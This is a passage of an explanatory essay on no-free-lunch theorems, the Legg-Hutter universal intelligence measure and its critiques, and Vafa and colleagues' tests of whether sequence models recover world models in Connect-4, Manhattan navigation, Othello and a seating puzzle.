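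Wolpert says that he never assumed the uniform weighting was true of the world, and that the theorems are a tool for finding out which assumptions a learner needs. That is a sensible use of them, but it doesn't support the stronger claim from his earlier work that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who quote that claim, argue that anyone who makes it has to justify the uniform weighting, and that Wolpert hasn't.

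The assumption can be part of a definition of intelligence. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, say that intelligence only helps in worlds with regularities, so an intelligent system can beat the average there and do worse elsewhere. They admit they are assuming these regularities exist. A system that assumes more can be more efficient but is also more likely to be wrong about the world it ends up in.

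### Results that need no weights

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) calls results like Wolpert's *measure-relative* because they depend on how one weights the possible situations. He notes that in some of these results, certain methods succeed in every relevant situation, yet all have the same expected performance.

A search game shows how that can happen. Suppose somebody hides a ball under one of eight cups. Any search that never lifts the same cup twice will always find the ball. If the ball is equally likely to be under each cup, every such search takes 4.5 lifts on average, including one that lifts the cups in random order.

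Belot is mainly interested in *absolute* results, which don't use weights. In his simplest case, a predictor guesses each bit of an infinite sequence and succeeds if every guess is right from some point on. The repeater succeeds on the sequences that eventually become all 0s or all 1s. Its opposite succeeds on the ones that eventually alternate forever. Belot proves that every predictor has a rival that succeeds only on sequences where the first one fails. He also proves that every predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on uncountably many.

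Some predictors are still better than others by this standard. For example, one that repeats the bit before last succeeds on every sequence where either the repeater or the opposite rule does, namely those that eventually become constant and those that eventually alternate. No predictor is best, because for any predictor there is another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that these differences go against the claim that all learners are equivalent.

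Belot's standard also separates the repeater from guessing by coin toss, which has zero probability of being right from some point on, whatever the sequence. Averaging would hide even that difference, because if fair coin tosses determine every bit, the probability that the sequence eventually becomes constant is zero, and so the repeater's average success is also zero.

No test can show whether a predictor meets this standard, because its first hundred predictions, right or wrong, don't determine how it will do on the rest. Belot also uses more lenient standards, such as letting a predictor make mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough. Every predictor then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, so he can no longer show that failure is more common by counting sequences. He turns to topology, which offers other ways to define a small set, and acknowledges that those results partly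 depend on the choice of topology.

In his concluding remarks, Belot describes adopting a learning method as making a bet about the world. He sees no difference, without further structure, between the set of sequences on which an inductive predictor succeeds and the set on which its counter-inductive rival does. Strong enough assumptions make learning possible. For instance, someone who knows that a coin with a fixed bias is producing the bits can easily estimate the bias from the data.

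### Giving simple patterns more weight

A popular assumption is that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, examine how this assumption affects optimisation, the task of finding the input that gives a function its highest value. A drug company, for example, may want to find the best mixture of chemicals with as few experiments as possible. A no-free-lunch theorem for this task shows that if all functions are equally likely, a method that moves towards higher values takes as long on average to find the highest one as a method that moves towards lower values.

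The *universal distribution* instead gives a function f the weight

m(f) = c × 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces f, and c makes the weights add up to 1. A function whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. Everitt and colleagues argue that if some unknown program generated the function, it is more natural to treat all programs equally than all functions. Feeding random coin tosses into a universal computer as its program gives roughly the same distribution. This is yet another way to treat all possibilities equally, and it favours patterns that are easy to describe.

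The universal distribution also breaks the tie between searches. All searches tie on every measure of performance only if functions that have the same values in a different order have the same weight. In the game with eight cups, this means each cup must be equally likely to hide the ball. Suppose instead that the first cup hides it half the time and the other seven share the rest equally. Lifting the cups from left to right then takes three lifts on average, and lifting them from right to left takes six. The universal distribution gives a list of steadily rising values far more weight than most shuffled versions of that list, because a shorter program can produce the rising list.

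Everitt and colleagues find that there is a free lunch, but it is small. Under weak assumptions, no computable search method can do much better than random search. One reason is that a function can be designed to defeat a particular method by putting the highest value in the last place the method looks. If the method is short, the program for that function is short too, so the universal distribution gives the function a fair amount of weight.

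The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes the lengths of the shortest programs by a limited amount, which matters little for very long patterns but can be the largest factor for a three-bit sequence. In a language with one-symbol commands for printing 010 and 101, those would be the simplest sequences, and the opposite rule could beat the repeater. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter nevertheless use simplicity weights to define a measure of intelligence, and Bill Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of that measure.

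### Copying whatever has worked

The philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic doesn't guarantee that it will, and appealing to past experience would be circular. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls the no-free-lunch theorem a radicalized version of Hume's scepticism. His answer is *meta-induction*, or tracking how well various prediction methods have done and relying on the successful ones.

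Suppose a copier always goes with whichever of the repeater and the opposite rule has more hits so far, and follows the repeater in a tie. Here are their hits on four regular sequences of 100 bits:

| Sequence | Repeater | Opposite | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All 1s | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| 0101… | 1 | 99 | 98 |
| 1010… | 0 | 100 | 99 |

The copier averages 98.75 on these four sequences, while the repeater and its opposite average 50 each. Over all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of this length, the copier also averages 50, because low scores on other sequences offset its high scores on these. Its worst case is a sequence in which every bit is the reverse of what it predicts. It gets no hits there, although the two methods it copies get 50 each.

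Schurz therefore prefers a method that blends the predictions of other methods to one that copies the current leader. The blend gives more weight to methods that have been doing better than it has. Because it can forecast values between 0 and 1, it isn't completely wrong each time even if the outcomes always go against its forecasts. In the long run, it does at least as well on every possible sequence as the best method whose predictions it can access, and on some sequences it does better than many inferior methods.

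This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because the uniform weighting gives zero probability to all the infinite sequences on which meta-induction outperforms the inferior methods. Schurz thinks ruling those sequences out in advance would be a mistake, since they are the only ones on which intelligent prediction can succeed. In the short run, meta-induction usually does slightly worse than the best available method. He considers that acceptable because meta-induction does well on regular sequences and avoids heavy losses on adversarial ones.

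Wolpert accepts that such guarantees exist but thinks they show less than Schurz claims. The guarantees compare methods on the same sequence, while his theorems compare averages calculated separately for each method. He also argues that the guarantees are weak for actual science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and don't revise them after each new observation. He adds that for any method of this kind, under some weightings it does worse than guessing and its exact opposite does better. Schurz agrees that such weightings exist, but points out that the argument assumes the method has no access to its opposite's predictions, which it would otherwise start to follow.

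Schurz's guarantee is an advantage that doesn't depend on any weighting, but it is relative to the methods available. If they all toss coins, matching the best of them still means getting about half the bits right, so a meta-inductivist can use a sound method and still score at chance level.

### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend learning methods in relative terms. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorems treat learners as receiving only data, although many standard methods also need a *model*, such as a set of candidate rules. The user chooses this model, which expresses their assumptions about the task.

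One of their main examples is *empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the candidate rule with the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose there are M candidate rules and n training examples, all drawn independently from the same source. Then the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln M / 2n)

With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.059. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, the chosen one will be wrong less than 16% of the time on average. The guarantee holds for any source of examples. A learner that picks the rule with the *most* training errors gets equally close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the idea that the two methods are equally justified. Anyone who thinks a set of rules contains a good one has a reason to pick the rule with the fewest training errors.

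If all target functions are equally likely and there are very many possible cases, nearly every rule in a small set will be wrong about half the time. Coming within six percentage points of the best rule is then little or no better than guessing. The guarantee and Wolpert's theorem are both true, and whether the learner scores above chance depends on whether the set contains a good rule.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. The copier uses much the same principle as empirical risk minimisation, choosing between the repeater and the opposite rule, but someone can construct a sequence in which it predicts every bit wrong. Each new bit in that sequence depends on what the copier would predict, so the earlier bits aren't an independent sample of what comes next.

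That leaves the question of how to justify the model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) restates the position that a method can be justified relative to a model, but no model has an absolute justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that defending a model requires further assumptions, which need their own defence, and that this soon leads back to Hume's problem. They regard deep neural networks as an especially hard case because the boundary between method and model is much less clear.

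## Averaging over all computable environments: the Legg-Hutter measure

Even if no weighting of patterns has an absolute justification, we can choose one openly and ask what the resulting average measures. Legg and Hutter did this for intelligence in general in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying how psychologists and AI researchers define intelligence, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula expresses this as a weighted sum over every environment a computer program can describe.

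### The formula

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well it is doing, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess.

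The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ if the interaction never ends. To keep this number finite, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards can't add up to more than 1. The rewards can still continue forever if they shrink fast enough, for example ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on.

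The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the simplicity weight from the universal distribution. K(μ) is now the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and one whose shortest program is 4 bits long has a weight of 1/16. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ can't exceed 1 either.

An agent's score profile is the list of its V(π, μ) for all environments. Different profiles can tie here too, since earning all the reward in one 3-bit environment adds as much to the total score as earning all the reward in two 4-bit environments.

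Legg and Hutter couldn't give all environments the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an IQ test, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers, but its next value, 58, would be marked wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same kind of choice, and with these weights it scores higher, on average, by choosing the simple explanation.

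The bet can go badly wrong in a single environment. Suppose a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, and the player wins the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says yes, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter use this story to distinguish intelligence from success on one occasion, and they average over environments to remove the effect of luck.

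### How a learner outscores a guesser

In the game with two coins, a player who picks 0, 1 or 2 at random is right a third of the time, however biased the coins are. A player who always says 1 is right half the time with fair coins, but only 18% of the time if each coin lands heads with probability 90%. A learner that counts the heads will settle on 1 for the fair coins and on 2 for the biased ones, and will eventually be right about 50% and 81% of the time.

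Legg and Hutter's simplest learner works in much the same way. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time it picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks a random action. Legg and Hutter argue that nearly every environment has some regularity that the learner can exploit with such a table, so it gets a higher total than the random agent.

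It also scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess would have a weight of only about 1 in 10³⁰¹ even if its rules fitted into a 1,000-bit program. In simple environments, Deep Blue doesn't use regularities that the table would capture.

The learner doesn't do best in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting gives a sixteenth of the reward that sliding down would give in the same round. Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next round. All rewards halve each round. An agent that looks only at the next reward always rests. An agent that flips a coin climbs half the time and collects 3.6 times as much reward. A learner that plans two rounds ahead always climbs and collects even more.

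AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible Υ. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

Some environments give every agent the same reward. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex, richly structured one that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, even if it does nothing. They still weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the whole environment, not just the parts that affect reward. Such an environment adds the same amount to every agent's total, so it doesn't change their ranking. But we can learn little from a total above 0 until we know what a random agent would get.

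### Hibbard's finite version

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard doubted that simple environments deserve the most weight. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), he points out that short programs make good answers, but the programs in this measure are the questions, and longer programs make harder questions. Lucky choices in the first rounds of a simple environment can therefore count for more than good choices in a very difficult one. This is hard to avoid with infinitely many environments, because the weights have to shrink towards zero somewhere.

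Hibbard therefore replaced the computer programs with *finite-state machines*. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state, the observation and the reward for each state and action. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states and allowed only those that never enter the same state twice. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, which is the average of the possible rewards, or ½ if those rewards are 0 and 1.

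The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with a machine that gives 0, and whose table is otherwise identical. The agent behaves the same way in both machines until it reaches that state, because it can't notice the difference earlier, and it never returns there to use what it learned. This is Wolpert's result for agents that act instead of only predicting.

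Without the ban on repeated states, equal weights would not guarantee a tie. Suppose an environment has one state and two buttons. Each button always gives the same reward, either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. An agent presses the left button, then presses it again if the reward was 1 and tries the right one if it was 0. Its expected reward is ½ in the first round and ¾ in the second, while a coin-flipper's is ½ in both.

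Hibbard thinks the ban is realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the physical universe from ever returning to exactly the same state. People learn anyway because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure needs weights that let agents predict the future from the past. He suggests using environments written in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting both a minimum and a maximum program length.

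### The choice of machine

Like the universal distribution, the measure depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *universal Turing machine* that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter expect the effect on K to be small for reasonable machines, because switching from one machine to another changes K by at most the length of a translator between them. But because the weights are powers of 2, a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

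Hibbard showed that, for any environment, one can build a machine on which the program "1" produces that environment and all others need very long programs. The chosen environment then has a weight of ½, and the combined weight of the others can be made arbitrarily small. An agent's "universal" intelligence is therefore little more than half its score in a single environment.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs machines that do more damage, including one that makes all agents tie. Suppose only the first m rounds count and the agent has two buttons. Every program on this machine starts with m extra bits, one per round, and the machine swaps the buttons in each round whose bit is 1. Each environment therefore comes in 2^m versions, one for each pattern of swaps, and their programs are equally long. Averaged over these versions, pressing left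 is as good as pressing right in every round, so every policy has the same value.

Hibbard had wanted a machine like this but couldn't construct one for the original measure, which counts only the shortest program for each environment. He noted that it would be possible if the measure counted all programs, and Leike and Hutter's construction counts them all. They call their machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and works only for that m.

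Another of their machines puts most of the weight on an environment that gives no more reward once the agent departs from a favoured policy, which can be any computable policy. If that policy is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also show that for any version of AIXI there is a machine on which it scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. They do this with an environment that punishes the agent for ever if it starts with AIXI's first action and rewards it for ever if it starts with any other.

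AIXI uses simplicity weights in its own reasoning, so a bad machine can also make AIXI itself perform worse. If each bit to predict is worth one point, such weights can make AIXI stick to a rule that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine to which the choice could be restricted. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is subjective. I think the bizarre machines matter mainly because they rule out a general proof that a better learner gets a higher Υ on every machine.

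### Rewards and punishments in mirror image

Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards from −1 to 1, where negative rewards are punishments. Every environment then has a *dual*, in which each reward becomes an equally large punishment and vice versa. Each agent also has a dual, which behaves as the agent would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards.

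Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons on each of ten turns. In the plain game, left gives a reward of 0.1 and right gives −0.1. The mirror game swaps these rewards. The learner in this table starts with left, stays with a button after a reward and switches after a punishment.

| Agent | Plain game | Mirror game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipper (expected) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "left" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
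| Learner | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Learner's dual | −0.8 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Learner or its dual, by one coin toss at the start | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

Alexander and Hutter prove that the same pattern holds across all environments if each one has the same weight as its mirror image. They get such weights by making every program begin with a keyword, POS or NEG, where NEG reverses the rewards. An agent and its dual then have opposite scores. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score is 0.

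That includes agents with impressive skills. A chess program that always plays to win and ignores rewards would be rewarded for winning in ordinary chess and punished equally in the mirror version, where the aim is to lose. Its score would be 0, the same as the coin-flipper's, even though the coin-flipper loses nearly every game and so gets roughly the opposite result in each version. A score of 0 is a fair measure of how well the program pursues whatever goal it is given, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the program can play chess.

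Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of the score, which would give the learner and its dual the same credit. That makes sense if the dual needs as much ingenuity to collect punishments as the learner needs to avoid them. The chess program's score would still be 0.

### A tie that hyperreal numbers can break

In the button game, the zeros come from gains and losses that cancel. Alexander and Pedersen, in *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, found a tie at 0 with a different cause. Their environment, the Garden of Eden, gives the agent a reward of 1 at the start and has one forbidden action. The first time the agent takes that action, it loses the 1, and nothing it does afterwards affects its reward.

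Suppose a careful agent takes the forbidden action with probability 1% on each turn, and a reckless one takes it with probability 99%. After 100 turns, the careful agent still has its reward with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the reckless agent with probability 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But V is the expected reward over an endless interaction, and both probabilities shrink to 0 as the turns go on, so both agents have a value of exactly 0.

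Alexander and Pedersen then choose a machine that gives every environment the same weight as its mirror image, except for the Garden, which gets ½ while its mirror image gets ¼. Neither agent responds to rewards, so each agent's score in any other environment cancels with its score in the mirror image. That leaves (½ − ¼) × V = V/4, where V is the agent's score in the Garden. This total is 0 for both agents, while an agent that never takes the forbidden action would get ¼.

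The proposed repair keeps the whole sequence of expected scores after 1, 2, 3 and more turns, instead of only the number the sequence approaches. Each sequence then represents a *hyperreal number*. The hyperreals include all the real numbers and also infinitesimals, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

To compare two sequences, Alexander and Pedersen treat each turn as a vote for the agent that is ahead at that point. A *free ultrafilter* fixes in advance which sets of turns count as majorities. For any set of turns, either that set or the set of all other turns is a majority. Adding turns to a majority leaves it a majority, the turns shared by two majorities also form a majority, and no single turn can decide the result. The careful agent is ahead on every turn, so it wins under any such rule. Its score is still infinitesimal but larger than the reckless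 agent's.

The new scores differ from the old ones by at most an infinitesimal amount, so they can break some ties but never reverse a ranking. The chess program still ties with the coin-flipper on a fully symmetric machine because their gains and losses cancel after every finite number of turns, leaving not even an infinitesimal difference between their scores.

Discounting later rewards would be a simpler repair. Alexander and Pedersen admit that this would remove the paradox, but note that Legg and Hutter had good reasons to avoid it. A fixed discount rate limits how far ahead an agent has to plan, and for any limit there are tasks that require planning further. One could also object that the machine is contrived. Alexander and Pedersen reply that similar ties probably exist on familiar machines, but this is a conjecture because the sums are too hard to calculate.

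### Estimating the measure with random programs

No computer can calculate Υ exactly, but a computer can estimate it from a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated environments from random programs in BF, a tiny language with eight symbols for operations such as "move right" and "add one". They added a ninth symbol that produces random values. Longer programs are less likely to come up by chance, so the sampling gives them less weight without anyone having to calculate K.

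They let each agent interact with the sampled environments for a fixed number of rounds, with rewards between −100 and 100, and averaged the results. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, since some would never have stopped. One random bit in each program determines whether all the rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of 0, which is also what it scored in the tests. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) had suggested this baseline.

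Most of the agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, they finished in this order:

| Place | Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating what might happen |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
| 4 | Q(0) | Estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation |
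| 5 | Freq | Mostly picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| 6 | Random | Picks any action with equal probability |

Legg and Veness expected this order, and it held up when they changed details of the machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness regard the result as one encouraging data point on the choice of machine, but concede that other machines still need testing.

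Freq is the most informative entry for judging whether the score reflects understanding, because it beats guessing while ignoring its observations. It only has to find out which action gives the most reward overall. Short programs make this easier, and almost 40% of the valid programs in a separate sample had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness say that programs with fewer than five symbols don't produce very interesting environments, while many with 30 seemed incomprehensible to them.

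### People against a table of numbers

Most agents in such tests are programs, but a universal measure should also work for people. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, complain that existing tests for people and animals lack a mathematical foundation, can't be given to every kind of system, or, in most cases, both. The year before, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, built a test with an interface for people and used it to compare them with *Q-learning*, the method behind Q(0) in the table above.

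According to Legg and Veness, the environments had three, six or nine states, with random connections between them. Reward and punishment moved through these states along a fixed random path, and the agent had to work out where to go. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common file-compression tool, instead of searching for the shortest program.

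People did no better than Q-learning. This doesn't establish that a simple program is as intelligent as a person, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't claim that it did. They called the results highly informative and said the results raised many questions about using a universal distribution of environments. Legg and Veness suspect that people did no better because the environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people.

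That explanation is plausible, though it came after the result. Knowledge of objects, language and other people doesn't help anyone find a reward that moves through nine arbitrary states, while a program can find it by recording every outcome. Legg and Hutter had already wondered in 2007 whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. A tester could bring out the difference between a person and Q-learning by explaining in words that the reward will now follow the opposite path. A person could adjust at once, but the program would have to learn the new path by trial and error.

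### What the measure was meant to do

Legg and Hutter would not accept all of these difficulties as objections, because they offer a definition of intelligence, which they distinguish from a practical test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one without any regularity. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so some sequences will pass all the available checks without being random. They argue that this is a reason to look for better checks, not to change the definition.

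Legg and Hutter also say they don't care how an agent succeeds. In reply to Block's machine with its stored conversations, they argue that an agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and that it doesn't matter whether it does so with a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter later showed that a table can get as close to AIXI's score as one likes if later rewards count for less and less. The table only has to store AIXI's responses for the first k rounds, for a large enough k.

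This is a good defence of the measure as a definition of success, and it also explains why we shouldn't expect to learn from the score how an agent succeeded. A very high score on a reasonable machine means that the agent does well in most simple environments. But a middling score could come from broad, shallow learning, or from mastery of a few heavily weighted environments.

Legg and Hutter reply to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. They say that if understanding has no measurable effect on performance, it has no practical importance. If it does have an effect in some well-defined situation, then Υ includes that effect and so partly measures understanding. That is true, but the effect on Υ may be tiny. If understanding raises an agent's score from zero to the maximum in an environment whose shortest program has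 30 bits, it adds less than a billionth to the total, and a slightly luckier start in a simpler environment can cancel out that difference.

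## A random guesser that predicts legal moves, and a model of Manhattan's streets

Even within a single game, understanding can have a tiny effect on an average score. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game they call *cumulative Connect-4*. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A move is legal as long as the column has room. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks each column with probability 1/7, regardless of what is in the grid, picks a legal move in more than 99% of states.

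A state is the number of discs in each column. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ states. In 1,000⁷ of them, or 99.3%, no column is full and every move is legal. In nearly all the others, only one column is full, so the guesser picks a legal move six times out of seven. Averaged over all states, the probability that its move is legal is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

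Almost all the states in the average therefore do not test understanding. On a grid with the usual six rows, the same program would average 6/7, or 86%, with the same lack of understanding. Weighting the states by how often they come up in play makes little difference. If both players move at random on the tall grid, the guesser names a legal move about 98.5% of the time, because columns only fill up near the end.

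Anyone who works out the chance level can identify this guesser, because its 99.9% score is the chance level. But a program that keeps track of every disc would score only a tenth of a percentage point higher than one that ignores the grid.

### Exactly right and nearly right

Researchers who train a model on sequences of moves often want to know whether it has recovered a *world model*, meaning the states of the game and the rules that lead from one state to the next. Vafa and colleagues study worlds with a finite number of states, in which each legal move leads to exactly one new state. They prove that a model has recovered such a world if, after every legal sequence, it gives some probability to each legal next move and none to any illegal one.

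A sequence is legal if and only if each move is legal given the moves before it. A model that accepts exactly the legal moves at every step therefore accepts exactly the legal sequences, of any length.

This only works if the model is right in every state, including the rare ones. An average of 99.9% leaves room for errors in one state out of a thousand, and those may be the states where the rules forbid something. The guesser's errors add up over a whole game, so it has about a 1 in 94 billion chance of filling the tall grid without trying an illegal move.

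### Compression and distinction

Suppose two states of the game are identical except that the first column has room for two more discs in one and three in the other. If no other column is nearly full, the same single moves and pairs of moves are legal in both states. A difference appears only when a player tries to drop a third disc into the first column. The *Myhill-Nerode theorem*, a result about formal languages from the late 1950s, guarantees that for any two states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, provided the list of states contains no duplicates. But that sequence may be long. For one pair of states that Vafa and colleagues show, the shortest such sequence has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to distinguish the two states.

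They use this idea to build two tests. The *compression* test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The state alone determines which continuations are legal, so a model should allow the same ones after both sequences. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every move in it more than a threshold probability, usually 1%.

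They score the answers by comparing *boundaries*. The boundary between states A and B contains the continuations that are legal from A but become illegal from B only at the last move. Suppose a grid has two columns. In A, the left column has one free slot and the right has two, while in B, the left has two and the right has one. The boundary then contains three continuations: right-right, left-right-right and right-left-right.

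*Boundary recall* is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model allows after a sequence leading to A and rejects after a sequence leading to B. A model that does this only for right-right has a recall of ⅓. *Boundary precision* is the share of the model's own boundary that is correct. If the model handles right-right correctly but also wrongly treats left-left as legal from A and illegal from B, its precision is ½.

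The guesser allows every continuation after every sequence, so its recall is 0 for every pair of different states, however tall the grid is. But it gets a perfect score on the compression test because it treats all sequences alike, including those that lead to the same state. By contrast, a program that stored every sequence separately could tell all the states apart but would also treat sequences that led to the same state as different.

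### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then tried the tests on navigation, using the pickup and drop-off points of taxi rides in Manhattan in early 2014 and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One set of training routes contained the shortest path for each ride. A second contained the shortest paths after they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks around the map. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW".

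They trained *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The model for shortest paths had 89 million parameters and learned from 2.9 million routes. The other two had 1.5 billion parameters each. One learned from 31 million noisy shortest paths, and the other from 91 million random walks. All three used the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and are small by current standards.

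On trips between new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were legal. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. All three models scored almost perfectly on the usual next-move test.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
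| Noisy shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The true map | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. The researchers sample 30 continuations after one route, and the model fails if a single turn in any of them falls below the threshold after the other route. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 2.3% per continuation could therefore produce a score of 0.50. Strictness doesn't explain the shortest-path model's score, though. It still scored only 0.14 when tested with 10 continuations, so most pairs of routes failed within those 10.

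The random-walk model had a perfect compression score in comparisons of only the next turn, but 0.50 in comparisons of whole continuations. Its scores also depend on the threshold. In a smaller run with a threshold of 0.01%, it reached 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction scores. At 0.0001%, its compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11 because it now allowed nearly everything, like the guesser. The other two models had distinction scores below 0.5 at every threshold.

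Vafa and colleagues had each model produce 6,400 routes, then tried to draw a street map that would make those routes possible. The drawing program kept the real intersections and invented a street only when a route required one. The random-walk model's map still contained many impossible streets, including some labelled northwest that ran east and others that would need flyovers. The researchers also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random slips do not fully explain the model's errors.

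The researchers also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. With random detours at 1% of steps, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10% it was 8%, and at 50% it was zero. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time with random detours at half of the steps. At three quarters of the steps, its share was 74%, or 51% when the researchers always chose the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

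Random walks were better training data, probably because they include many routes that no sensible driver would take. A model trained only on shortest paths gets no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

### Othello and a seating puzzle

A model trained only to predict moves can pass both the compression and distinction tests. Vafa and colleagues examined two existing transformers that predict moves in the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both did well on the next-move test, but the championship model scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00.

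The detour results again matched those of the tests. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the championship model's moves, only 5% of its games remained valid. At least 96% of the synthetic model's games remained valid at every detour rate, so its world model was close to complete by these measures.

Language models had more trouble with a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 always found the right arrangement when the statements it was given fixed everyone's seat. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected the same statement after the other. It scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The paper's text gives the best compression score of any language model as below 40%, but its results list 0.53 for Qwen 1.5, the highest of the eight.

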